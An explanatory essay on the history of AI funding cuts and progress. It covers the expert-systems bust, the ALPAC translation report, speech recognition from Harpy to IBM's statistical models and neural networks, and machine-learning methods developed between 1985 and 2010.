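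Hendler's 2008 account puts more weight on causes outside the technology. According to *NLP Meets the World*, he argued that the American funding cuts of the 1970s took five to ten years to have an effect, because projects that already had funding ran to completion. But the effects of cuts made in 1973 or 1974 would then have appeared by 1984, in the middle of the boom, and DARPA had hardly reduced its support for the largest university programmes. His point about cheaper hardware fits the events of 1987 much better.

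Hendler was right that some expert systems continued to do well in industry. Gaines describes one at the drug company Eli Lilly that monitored fermentation tanks and saved an expert 40 hours a month. Gensym, which sold the underlying software, had revenues of $36 million around 2000. The method still worked for narrow, stable tasks, as it had in XCON's early years, but these cases don't show that anyone had found an affordable way to maintain rules about a wide or fast-changing subject.

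### What shrank, and for how long

Conference attendance shows how far interest fell. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* reports that about 5,100 people attended the 1986 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had 80,000 square feet of commercial exhibits. Gaines recalls more than 7,500 people at the international conference a year earlier. In his next column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh totals attendance across the AI conferences and finds a peak in 1986, a sharp drop, a low around 1999 and a full recovery only in the early 2010s. Menzies's chart of the AAAI meeting alone shows attendance levelling off earlier, from 1995.

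Attendance figures overstate the damage to research because many visitors in the 1980s had come to buy or sell. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, attributes the crowds and much of the association's income at the time to the expert-systems boom. Gaines found that the exhibition floors had almost disappeared by 2000. But researchers also felt the change. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that between 1993 and 1995 the field still worried about a winter and needed a realistic account of what it could contribute.

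The gap in Turing Awards for AI from 1995 to 2010 is a poor guide to what researchers achieved in those years, because the award usually comes long after the work. Feigenbaum shared the 1994 award, well into the slump, for research he had begun in the 1960s. Judea Pearl won the 2011 award for methods of reasoning with probabilities, many of which he had developed in the 1980s. The gap is better evidence of AI's standing among other computer scientists.

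University teaching held up much better. In 1968 the ACM's model curriculum included AI as an advanced option among its 22 courses. The 1991 version, published after the bust, made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every computer science student, although it gave the subject only nine lecture hours. Haigh has found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established AI professors left in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The winter therefore harmed people entering the field more than those with permanent posts.

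Haigh reports that AI funding and research grew in South Korea, where researchers could read the same papers and use the same methods as Americans. If everyone had concluded that AI as a whole was at a dead end, Korean funders should have pulled back too. Their confidence does not prove that Korean systems were improving, but it suggests that American institutions and markets caused much of the American winter.

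### A plateau of one method

The evidence suggests that one method, writing rules by hand, had reached a plateau in how much a system could cover. Nobody gave successive expert systems the same test every year, so we cannot chart their performance over time. XCON was still accurate in 1986, on a growing range of products. But each extension made the next one more expensive, and Cyc, which had far more ambitious aims, did not reach the point where it could extend itself. Both projects still had money when these problems appeared.

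The technology also faced a theoretical limit. Gaines notes that drawing conclusions in even a moderately expressive language for representing knowledge can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case. More money would have paid for more rule-writers and faster machines, but it would not have removed that limit.

The field as a whole did not stall. Speech recognition progressed within the same DARPA programme that dropped the land vehicle, and work on statistical methods and neural networks continued. The programme had also funded Navlab, a self-driving vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon. Menzies reports that a Navlab van crossed the United States in 1995 with a computer steering for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles, while people worked the brake and accelerator.

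Even symbolic AI improved in some areas. In the 1990s researchers developed programs that tackled logical problems by making a random guess and repeatedly adjusting it, instead of working through the possibilities in order. According to Menzies, these programs could handle sets of statements orders of magnitude larger than before, which weakened Lighthill's objection about the combinatorial explosion. In 1999 a NASA program that planned its own actions and diagnosed faults ran a spacecraft for more than a day without help from the ground. Its designers still had to write the program's description of the spacecraft by hand, which was manageable for one machine with a fixed set of parts.

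## Did speech recognition and translation advance when their funding was cut?

Speech recognition advanced after its public funding was cut, mainly because IBM paid for it. Machine translation nearly vanished from American laboratories but continued in Europe, Canada and Japan. These two fields are the closest thing to a historical test of whether progress depends on public money, because both lost American public funding at known dates and researchers measured some of the results. Progress in speech recognition later slowed in the 2000s, even though funding was good.

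### The ALPAC report

From the mid-1950s the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for programs to translate Russian scientific papers. In October 1963 they asked for an independent review. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, a research manager at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

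ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had produced a useful machine translation of general scientific text without human help, or would soon. After eight years of work, Georgetown University's project still needed people to correct the output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In a reading test the committee cited, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers scored 29% lower on comprehension and were 21% slower than people who read human translations. After editors corrected the machine's text, comprehension was still 13% lower.

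The committee doubted that the government needed the technology at all. The historian Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that a federal translation service had about 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 of them in a typical month. The service charged $16 per 1,000 English words. The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine translations, which science editors tended to rank lower than human ones.

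ALPAC wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, and to pay for practical aids such as specialised glossaries for human translators. Reviewers at the academy feared that agencies would use the report to stop all research on language, so Pierce added an estimate that the science needed four or five centres and a total of $2.5 million to $3 million a year. By ALPAC's count, the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years, so Pierce was asking for more each year than the average of about $2 million the field had received.

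### Translation after 1966

American funding for machine translation fell sharply, and Hutchins writes that it stayed low for about twenty years. Some of the decline came before the ALPAC report. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. ALPAC's figures show Defense Department spending falling from about $2.4 million in fiscal 1964 to $1 million in fiscal 1965, although the yearly totals had always varied widely. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

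The damage to the field's reputation was worse. Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about". In 1968 the field's professional society dropped "Machine Translation" from its name, according to Church and Liberman's *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021).

It is harder to say whether the programs had stopped improving. ALPAC printed four systems' recent translations of a Russian article on space biology, one of which translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". It then printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration and pointed out that the older ones were easier to read. This is poor evidence that progress had stopped, because the 1954 program had a vocabulary of 250 words and only had to translate 49 sentences that its designers had chosen. Hutchins rightly calls the comparison a flaw in the report, while agreeing that the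 quality was poor in 1966 and did not justify the money spent.

Work on practical systems continued, and the clearest effect of the cut was on where the work took place. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, developed Systran, which the US Air Force began using in 1970 and the European Commission bought in 1976. A Canadian system started translating weather forecasts in 1977. Hutchins's later history, *Machine Translation*, describes a wider revival in the 1980s based on new kinds of rules. Nobody gave the systems of 1966 and 1980 the same test, so we cannot calculate how fast they improved.

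### Pierce's letter and DARPA's speech programme

In 1969 Pierce also attacked speech recognition, in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". The speech researcher Sadaoki Furui (2015) summarises the letter in a retrospective of the same name. Pierce argued that people hear only part of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, for example, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. He inferred that general speech recognition would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, so it was a long way off. He also accused the field of deception and of wasting money, saying its researchers had learned nothing solid.

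John McCarthy of Stanford drafted a reply, but wrote that Pierce's standing with research funders worried him more than the arguments did. Bell Labs stopped its own speech recognition research. Furui reports that it resumed the work a few years later, when Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

Contrary to Pierce's advice, DARPA began a five-year programme with numerical targets in 1971. By 1976 a system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of the sentences.

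Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon met the targets. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes a series of programs that the group built partly to learn from their faults. The first, shown in 1972, got 45% of words wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, was more accurate but five to ten times slower. In September 1976 the group demonstrated Harpy, which had a vocabulary of 1,011 words for a document-search task. It got 3% of the words wrong and misinterpreted 5% of the sentences.

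Harpy stored all the permitted sentences as paths through one large network of sounds. As a person spoke, it followed several promising paths at once and dropped any that fell too far behind the best. This kept the search small, but the program depended on its restricted grammar and on samples of each speaker's voice. Reddy reported that Harpy got 2% of spoken digits wrong with those samples, 7% when it used general samples for 20 speakers, half of them new, and up to 11% over the telephone. Harpy needed only about a tenth of the computing that DARPA's targets allowed, but on Carnegie Mellon's computer it still took about 80 times as long to process a sentence as a person took to say it.

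Accounts of how the programme ended conflict. BBN, a company in the programme, was still reporting progress for the months from November 1975 to January 1976, and Harpy was demonstrated later still. These dates do not fit one popular version, in which DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974 because it had expected a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands and felt cheated when the words had to come in a particular order. The 1971 targets had allowed a restricted grammar, so DARPA had no reason to feel cheated about that. Reddy says the researchers met their goal on time and within budget.

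It seems more likely that the programme ran for its planned five years and that DARPA then chose not to fund a successor. Lea's *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions* mentions a review that was still preparing recommendations after the programme had ended, so researchers had some hope of a sequel. DARPA did not return to speech recognition on a large scale until the mid-1980s, partly through its Strategic Computing Initiative. The gap in funding followed five years of rapid improvement, so a plateau cannot have caused it.

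### IBM's hidden Markov models

While DARPA was not funding speech recognition, IBM did much of the most important work. Haigh explains in his Communications of the ACM column that smaller computers were threatening IBM's business in the 1970s, and the company hoped speech recognition would give customers a reason to buy powerful mainframes. Fred Jelinek led IBM's speech recognition group. Baker, who had built Dragon, also worked there for a time.

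Jelinek's group used a hidden Markov model, as Baker had in Dragon. The model treats speech as a chain of hidden steps, such as words, each of which produces sounds. The computer receives only the sounds and has to work out which words most probably produced them. To do this, it learns from text how often one word follows another, and from recordings how often a word produces a given sound.

Suppose someone says "the ship sailed", but the vowel in "ship" is unclear and sounds more like the one in "sheep". The invented probabilities below show how the model computes which word is more likely.

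| | "the ship sailed" | "the sheep sailed" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this noun after "the" | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Probability that the noun produces the recorded sound | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability of "sailed" after this noun | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| All three multiplied together | 0.000008 | 0.00000012 |

After the second word, "sheep" leads "ship" by 0.0012 to 0.0008. The third word reverses the order, because "sailed" follows "ship" far more often than it follows "sheep", and "the ship sailed" ends up about 67 times as probable. The sound of "sailed" fits both sentences equally well, so it does not affect the choice. Real systems apply the same method to much shorter pieces of sound within each word.

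The computer does not have to check every possible sentence. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the number of ten-word sequences has 37 digits. But if the probability of each word depends only on the word before it, the computer can keep just the most probable sequence ending in each of the 5,000 words. Each further word then takes 25 million comparisons, however long the sentence is. This method avoids the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described, but ignores connections between words that are far apart.

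To train the model, the computer starts with rough guesses and works out which stretches of a recording probably match which parts of the transcript. It then adjusts the probabilities to fit and repeats the process. Training required a lot of text, which was hard to find before the web. IBM's best source was about 100 million words of legal documents that had been typed into computers for its defense in an antitrust case.

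By 1984 IBM had a system that reliably transcribed speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, about five times Harpy's. The system had no practical use yet because a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. Cheaper computers solved that problem, and by the end of the 1990s people could dictate to an ordinary home computer.

Pierce was right that listeners depend on their expectations, but IBM showed that a program could derive useful expectations from word counts. DARPA had classed its speech programme as artificial intelligence, but IBM did not describe Jelinek's work that way. The cut removed the main public funder of speech recognition in the United States, and IBM kept the research going for its own commercial reasons.

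### Translation by counting

In the late 1980s IBM applied the same approach to translation. Its researchers used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence, the program looked for an English sentence that was both probable as English and likely to have the French sentence as its translation.

The program learned the second kind of probability from pairs of sentences, without a dictionary. If it has only two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur", it starts by giving each of the three French words a one-third probability as a translation of "the". But "la" appears with "the" in both pairs, while "maison" and "fleur" each appear with it only once. After one round of counting, the probability of "la" for "the" rises to 50%, and after a second round to 60%. The probability of "maison" for "house"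 also rises to 50% in the first round. It reaches 57% in the second because "la" is now a more likely translation of "the" than "maison" is.

Haigh calls the results spectacular, which is fair given that the designers of IBM's program had written no grammar. In a 1993 DARPA comparison, the program produced more fluent English than Systran, which used the older approach, but conveyed the meaning of the French less accurately. By then DARPA was helping to pay for IBM's translation work, but the company had developed the method during the long gap in American government support.

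### What shared tests added

When DARPA resumed funding speech research, it changed how researchers proved their results. From 1987 it organised most of its speech and language research around common tasks, as Mark Liberman explained in a talk to the AAAS (2011). Every group received the same training data, and the US standards institute, now called NIST, scored their programs on recordings the groups had not seen. Liberman said the tests began as protection against fraud. They were also a good answer to Pierce's complaint that the field produced no solid knowledge.

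The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "the ship sailed at noon" and the program writes "the sheep sailed noon", it has made two errors in five words, a rate of 40%. The table gives rounded results for leading systems in these evaluations.

| Type of speech | Period | Word error rate |
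|---|---|---|
| Questions about naval ships, read aloud, 1,000 words in any order | Late 1980s | 29% |
| The same task | By the mid-1990s | 17% |
| Newspaper text, read aloud | Mid-1990s | 7% |
| Telephone conversations | Mid-1990s | 43% |
| Telephone conversations | 2000 | 19% |
| Telephone conversations | 2004 | 15% |

The first two rows use the same task, so they are good evidence of improvement. The telephone recordings changed from test to test, so those figures are only roughly comparable.

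No common test covers the gap between 1976 and the mid-1980s, but comparing two Carnegie Mellon programs gives a rough idea of the progress. In the late 1980s, Sphinx, which used hidden Markov models, recognised a vocabulary of nearly 1,000 words from speakers who had not helped to train it. With a loose grammar, it got about 6% of the words wrong. Harpy, the earlier program, had a slightly higher error rate on just ten digits. DARPA had resumed funding only a few years before Sphinx, so much of the improvement probably came from faster computers and from methods that IBM and others had developed without DARPA's money.

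Liberman gives DARPA a larger share of the credit. According to AAAI's summary of an article he wrote with Charles Wayne, the agency "produced the core enabling technologies" through clear targets, steady funding over several years and common tasks. In his 2018 talk *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, he argues that shared tests created research communities across organisations and countries, which helped move AI from hand-written rules to machine learning.

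IBM had a working statistical system three years before the common tasks began, which counts against the first claim. The second claim is stronger, because few groups could match IBM's computers or its collection of text, and shared data let smaller groups compete. Statistical methods then spread quickly. Church and Liberman recall that the main conference on computational linguistics had very few statistical papers in 1990, but that nearly all its papers were statistical ten years later. They also mention that much more data had become available and that researchers were tired of failing at very hard problems, so the common tasks don't fully explain the change.

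Church and Liberman think good ideas "rarely disappear completely, even during winters", because a few people keep working on them. The history of speech recognition supports this view, but we mostly hear about the ideas that somebody kept working on. Jelinek's group also needed large mainframes and a patient employer, and Hutchins's history of machine translation in the United States shows what could happen to a field that lacked both.

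### Slow progress with good funding

After 2000, speech recognition had money, shared tests and a growing market, but progress in recognising conversation slowed. The error rate on telephone calls had more than halved in about five years, but then fell only from 19% to 15% between 2000 and 2004. DARPA began a large programme in 2002 to reduce this kind of error.

Speech researchers noticed little change. Church and Liberman describe surveys that asked them when various advances would arrive. The typical answer was about ten years away in 1997, and it was the same in 2003. After a third survey in 2009, the organiser, Roger Moore, concluded that the future was "generally no nearer than it has been in the past". Church and Liberman infer from the first two surveys that there was little progress of any kind between 1997 and 2003, which goes too far given how much the error rate on telephone calls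 fell before 2000. But a program could improve a lot and still be far from useful. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear speech read aloud.

There are fewer comparable test results after 2004, because DARPA's next big language programme concentrated on Arabic and Chinese and NIST moved its English tests from telephone calls to meetings. This may explain part of the apparent plateau. Still, researchers had spent years adding data and refinements to hidden Markov models, and the gains were getting smaller.

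Neural networks ended the slow period. In 2011 a Microsoft team kept the hidden Markov model but used a neural network to estimate which sounds a recording contained. With the same training recordings, a standard older system got 24% of the words wrong on the telephone test from 2000, and the new one got 16% wrong. The best older systems combined several models and did better than 24%, so the reduction of about a third is more informative than either figure. By 2016 Microsoft had reduced the error rate on that test to about 6%, roughly the same as that of professional transcribers.

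The idea behind neural networks was decades old by then. Church and Liberman quote Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who had kept working on them, on why others were slow to adopt them. He said that when computers are too slow and experiments are hard to repeat, "people will find ways to dismiss good ideas".

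## What did machine learning achieve between 1985 and 2010?

Between 1985 and 2010, researchers developed many of the learning methods that later AI systems use. Some were good enough to sell almost at once, and by 1996 a neural network was reading cheques for American banks. Others solved only small test problems until computers became much faster and more data became available.

### Backpropagation

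A neural network can represent far more if it has units between its input and its output, but these "hidden" units make it harder to train. The output's error can be measured against the right answer, but nobody knows in advance what each hidden unit should do. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularised a solution called backpropagation, which others had also found. It calculates how a small change in each connection strength, or weight, would affect the error.

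Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y. The weight w connects x to h, and the weight v connects h to y:

h = s(wx)

y = vh

E = ½(y − d)²

Here s is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, d is the right answer, and E is the error. Changing v affects the error only through y. Changing w affects h, which affects y, which affects the error. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the effects along each path:

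effect of v on E = (y − d) × h

effect of w on E = (y − d) × v × h(1 − h) × x

The term h(1 − h) is the slope of the curve. Suppose x is 2, w is 0, v is 0.8 and the right answer is 1. Then h is 0.5, the output is 0.4, and the effects of v and w on the error are −0.3 and −0.24. Both are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. If the computer raises each weight by half the size of its effect, v by 0.15 and w by 0.12, the output rises from 0.4 to 0.53.

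Both products contain the factor y − d. In a large network, the computer calculates shared factors once for each unit and reuses them for the layer below. A single backward pass therefore gives the effect of every weight, whereas testing the weights one at a time would require running the network again for each one.

The 1986 tests were tiny. One network learned to recognise whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Another learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, such as who Colin's aunts were. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. Four questions are too few to measure accuracy, but the experiment showed that a network could find useful categories by itself. Its hidden units came to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family, although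 the input gave only names and relationships.

### Convolutional networks and cheques

In an ordinary network, a hidden unit that has learned to detect a corner in one part of an image can't detect corners elsewhere. A convolutional network solves this by using the same small set of weights across the whole image. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) describe LeNet-5, a convolutional network they built to read characters, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*.

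Each unit in LeNet-5's first layer receives a five-by-five patch of pixels. The layer has six groups, and all the units in a group share the same 25 weights and one extra constant, so each group detects one feature wherever it appears. This sharing means that 156 adjustable numbers control 122,304 connections. The next layer averages the results in two-by-two blocks, which discards the exact position of each feature. Later layers repeat these steps and combine simple features into larger ones. A 7, for example, has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down. Backpropagation sets the weights, so nobody has to describe these features to the program.

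The researchers trained many methods on 60,000 handwritten digits and compared them on the same 10,000 others. The simplest was a linear classifier, in which each pixel adds to or subtracts from a score for each possible digit, and the classifier picks the digit with the highest score.

| Method | Digits misread |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12% |
| Ordinary network with 300 hidden units | 4.7% |
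| LeNet-1, a smaller convolutional network designed around 1989 | 1.7% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, trained with added distorted images | 0.8% |

The ordinary network made about five times as many errors as LeNet-5 when trained on the same images, so the convolutional design clearly helped. But the researchers got some of the same improvement more simply by straightening slanted digits beforehand, which cut the ordinary network's error rate to 1.6%.

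To read a cheque, a program also has to find the amount, separate the characters and choose a reading that makes a valid sum. Banks considered a reader worth buying if it read half the cheques correctly and got fewer than 1% wrong, leaving the rest to staff. The new system read 82% of 646 business cheques correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly and also got 1% wrong. These cheques were machine-printed, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system read handwriting, although it also handled personal cheques.

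The equipment maker NCR built the system into its machines, and banks began using it in June 1996. LeCun and colleagues say twice that it processed millions of cheques a day, and once that it processed millions a month. By either figure, it was a large commercial use of neural networks in the middle of the AI winter.

### Support vector machines

Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues at Bell Labs developed a strong rival to neural networks, the support vector machine. It separates two classes by placing the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

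Suppose one class contains the numbers −2 and 2, and the other contains 0. No single cut on the number line separates them. If we square the numbers, the first class becomes 4 and 4 while the second stays at 0, and the best cut is at 2. For images, the equivalent of squaring is to multiply pixels together in pairs, but an image of 28 by 28 pixels has more than 300,000 pairs. Instead of computing them all, a support vector machine multiplies each pixel of a new image by the matching pixel of a training image, adds up the products and squares the total, which has the same effect as comparing all the pairs. It only has to do this for the training images that determine the boundary, called support vectors.

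A modified support vector machine matched LeNet-5's best error rate of 0.8% on handwritten digits. This was remarkable because the method had no built-in knowledge of images and would have done just as well if someone had shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. Its main drawback was the amount of computation it required. The standard version needed about 14 million multiplications to read one digit, although a compressed version needed only 650,000, about 60% more than LeNet-5.

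### Bayesian networks

Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, worked in mainstream AI, unlike most neural-network researchers. Most mainstream AI programs treated statements as either true or false. Haigh notes in his *Communications of the ACM* column on the winter years that some expert systems gave a level of confidence but calculated it from arbitrary rules. Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, showed how a program could use probability theory instead.

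The obstacle was the number of probabilities required. Four yes-or-no facts have 16 possible combinations, and 30 facts have more than a billion. A Bayesian network reduces the number by recording which facts directly affect which others. For example, a flat battery (B) or an empty tank (T) can stop a car from starting (S), and a flat battery can also stop the lights from working (L). The probability of any combination is then a product of simpler ones, where the vertical bar means "given":

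P(B, T, S, L) = P(B) × P(T) × P(S | B, T) × P(L | B)

The right-hand side needs eight numbers: one each for B and T, four for S and two for L. The full table would need 15, because the last of its 16 probabilities follows from the others. The saving grows quickly with the number of facts. For 30 facts with at most three direct causes each, 240 numbers are enough.

Suppose the battery is flat 10% of the time, the tank is empty 5% of the time, and the car fails to start only if at least one of these is true. It then fails 14.5% of the time. If it won't start, the probability of a flat battery rises from 10% to 69%. If the driver then finds that the tank is empty, the probability falls back to 10%, because the empty tank fully explains the failure. An expert system with the rule "if the car won't start, the battery is probably flat" would not withdraw its conclusion unless someone had written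 another rule for that case.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell said that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted the probabilistic approach within a few years. But experts often had to specify the links in a Bayesian network by hand, and exact calculations in a large network can take an impractical amount of computing. Today's large neural networks work differently, since their weights don't correspond to particular pieces of knowledge. Pearl has dismissed such methods as "just fitting a curve to data".

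### Temporal-difference learning and TD-Gammon

A game-playing program finds out whether it has won only at the end, when it is hard to tell which moves mattered. Richard Sutton's temporal-difference learning (1988) lets a program learn during the game by comparing each prediction with the next one:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate)

Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then at 60% after the next move. The later estimate is probably better because the game is closer to its end. If α, the learning rate, is 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 51%. After the last move, it uses the actual result in place of the next estimate.

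The full method also corrects the estimates for positions further back, by amounts that shrink by a factor λ at each step. In a neural network the estimates depend on the weights, so the program changes the weights instead. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule as:

change in w = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ∇Yₖ, summed from k = 1 to t

Yₜ is the prediction at step t, and ∇Yₖ measures how each weight affects the prediction at step k. With λ at 0.7, the previous position gets 70% of the correction and the one before that gets 49%.

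Tesauro used this rule to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that played both sides of every game. It began with random moves, so its early games could last thousands of steps instead of the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games and won a computer championship in 1989. When he added measurements he had designed by hand for the earlier program, TD-Gammon surpassed every other backgammon program.

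In 1991 TD-Gammon lost to top players by 13 points over 51 games, and in 1992 by 7 points over 38 games. A later version lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Luck with the dice makes such short matches an unreliable measure of skill, but the program also changed how experts played. For 30 years nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls the same way. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and within a few years nearly all of them had switched to it.

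Backgammon suited the method unusually well. Tesauro explained that the dice forced the program to explore many positions, and that a game eventually ended even if the moves were random. He expected more difficulty with chess and Go, in which a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it. Two decades later, DeepMind's Go programs surpassed human players by combining self-play with much larger networks and with search.

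### The LSTM memory cell

To understand speech or text, a network has to retain information about what came earlier. A recurrent network does this by feeding its previous state back in at each step. During training, backpropagation carries the error signal back through those steps, multiplying it by some factor at each one. With a factor of 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal remains after 100 steps, so the network learns nothing from distant words. With a factor of 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold, and training becomes unstable.

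In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution called long short-term memory (LSTM). Its central part is a memory cell that keeps its contents by default:

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × s(cₜ)

The stored value is c, and g is the new information. The input gate i and the output gate o are numbers between 0 and 1. They control how much of g enters the cell and how much of the cell's output the rest of the network receives. The function s keeps the output h within a fixed range. The cell adds new information to its old value without shrinking that value, so the error signal can pass back through c at full strength.

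For example, when the network reads "The keys to the cabinet are lost", the input gate opens at "keys" and the cell stores a 1 for plural. The gate stays closed for the next three words, so the singular "cabinet" does not overwrite the 1. When the network chooses a verb, the output gate opens and the stored 1 favours "are" over "is". The network learns from examples when to open each gate. In 2000 researchers added a third gate, which lets the cell erase its stored value.

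The 1997 experiments with long short-term memory (LSTM) networks used artificial sequences, some with gaps of 1,000 steps between the relevant items. LSTM networks won handwriting recognition competitions in 2009, and technology companies used them widely for speech recognition and translation in the 2010s.

### Navlab and ALVINN

DARPA wanted its self-driving land vehicle to reach 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, according to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). The main contractor, Martin, lost its role after a successful demonstration in 1987, according to FreakTakes, but Carnegie Mellon continued its Navlab project with a converted van.

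Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a neural network that steered a van. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and readings from a laser range finder, and its outputs represented 45 steering directions. After half an hour of training on simulated roads, it drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. A hand-written program at Carnegie Mellon drove the same course twice as fast on a more powerful computer, but its developers had spent many months reaching similar performance.

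The next version of ALVINN learned from a human driver in about five minutes. People mostly stay in the middle of the road, so the network at first had no examples of how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau solved this in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* by shifting each camera image sideways to make 14 more, and calculating for each one the steering that would bring the van back to the centre. ALVINN could then drive at 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, on dirt tracks, cycle paths and highways. Ernst Dickmanns's hand-written system in Germany was three times as fast, but worked only on motorways.

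DARPA continued to fund research on self-driving vehicles. *AVCS Research at Carnegie Mellon University* reports that work under a later DARPA programme produced vehicles that drove at up to 55 miles an hour (about 88 km/h) and covered more than 90 miles without human intervention. That speed exceeded the original plan's target for 1990, although the plan also included harder off-road driving.

Navlab's 1995 drive across the United States used RALPH, a new program by Pomerleau, instead of ALVINN. Todd Jochem, one of the two researchers on board, recalled in *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015) that Pomerleau had abandoned ALVINN months earlier because of its limits in speed and performance. The team built the vehicle and its software for less than $20,000, with a donated car and computer, and sold T-shirts to help pay for food and hotels. The team could also draw on a decade of publicly funded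 research, so the low cost is a little misleading.

### What worked at the time

Few of these projects depended on DARPA. The table shows who supported them and how later systems used the results.

| Work | Where | Who paid | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Cognitive science at San Diego, computer science at Carnegie Mellon | US Navy, System Development Foundation | Training nearly all neural networks |
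| Convolutional networks | Bell Labs, later AT&T Labs | AT&T | Image recognition |
| Support vector machines | Bell Labs | AT&T | A standard classification method of the 2000s |
| Bayesian networks | Computer science at UCLA | National Science Foundation | Diagnosis and the study of cause and effect |
| Temporal-difference learning | GTE Laboratories, IBM research | GTE, IBM | Programs that learn games by playing |
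| LSTM | Computer science at Munich, an AI institute in Lugano | German Research Foundation | Speech recognition and translation |
| ALVINN | Computer science at Carnegie Mellon | DARPA, US Navy, National Science Foundation | Learning to drive from human examples |

The Navy funded work on backpropagation through a programme for research on personnel and training, as an earlier report by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) shows. AT&T was a telephone company, and so was Sutton's employer, GTE, according to Tech Monitor's account of TD-Gammon. Such funders had reasons to keep funding this work that had little to do with the market for expert systems.

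Some of the gains during the winter were improvements in capability. On the same test digits, LeNet-5 made about half as many errors as the convolutional network of 1989. In backgammon, Robertie estimated that the best program of the 1970s would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players. He estimated a loss of 0.2 to 0.25 points a game for the 1991 version of TD-Gammon, and put the later version within a few hundredths of a point of the best players. These results are evidence that progress did not stop completely, but each program did only one narrow task.

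Most of the practical value of backpropagation and LSTM came later. Backpropagation made the cheque reader possible within ten years, but its broader success required far more computing and data. Training LeNet-5 took two to three days on one processor in 1998. It would have taken several weeks in 1989, and the researchers did not have enough data to try. In 2012, AlexNet, a much larger convolutional network trained on graphics chips, easily won a major image-recognition competition against programs that specialists had refined for years. AlexNet used some newer techniques, but its basic design came from the 1980s.

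Researchers in the 1990s also had sensible reasons not to prefer neural networks. Support vector machines were about as accurate at recognizing digits, and training them always found the best solution for the chosen settings, which backpropagation could not guarantee. LeCun and colleagues predicted in 1998 that the advantage of neural networks would grow as training sets became larger. They were right, but the tests available at the time could not confirm it.

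## Did the research continue under other names?

At the 1984 panel, Drew McDermott predicted that after a crash "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". Some researchers and companies did change names when the crash came, but much of the progress in machine learning during the winter came from people who had never called their work AI. The popular claim that AI never stopped and only changed its label lumps these two groups together, along with products that people stopped calling AI once they worked.

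### New names for old work

In 2005 John Markoff wrote in The New York Times that when AI's reputation was at its worst, some people in computing kept away from the name because they did not want to look like "wild-eyed dreamers". "Some" could mean a handful or most of the field, so his report doesn't establish how common this was.

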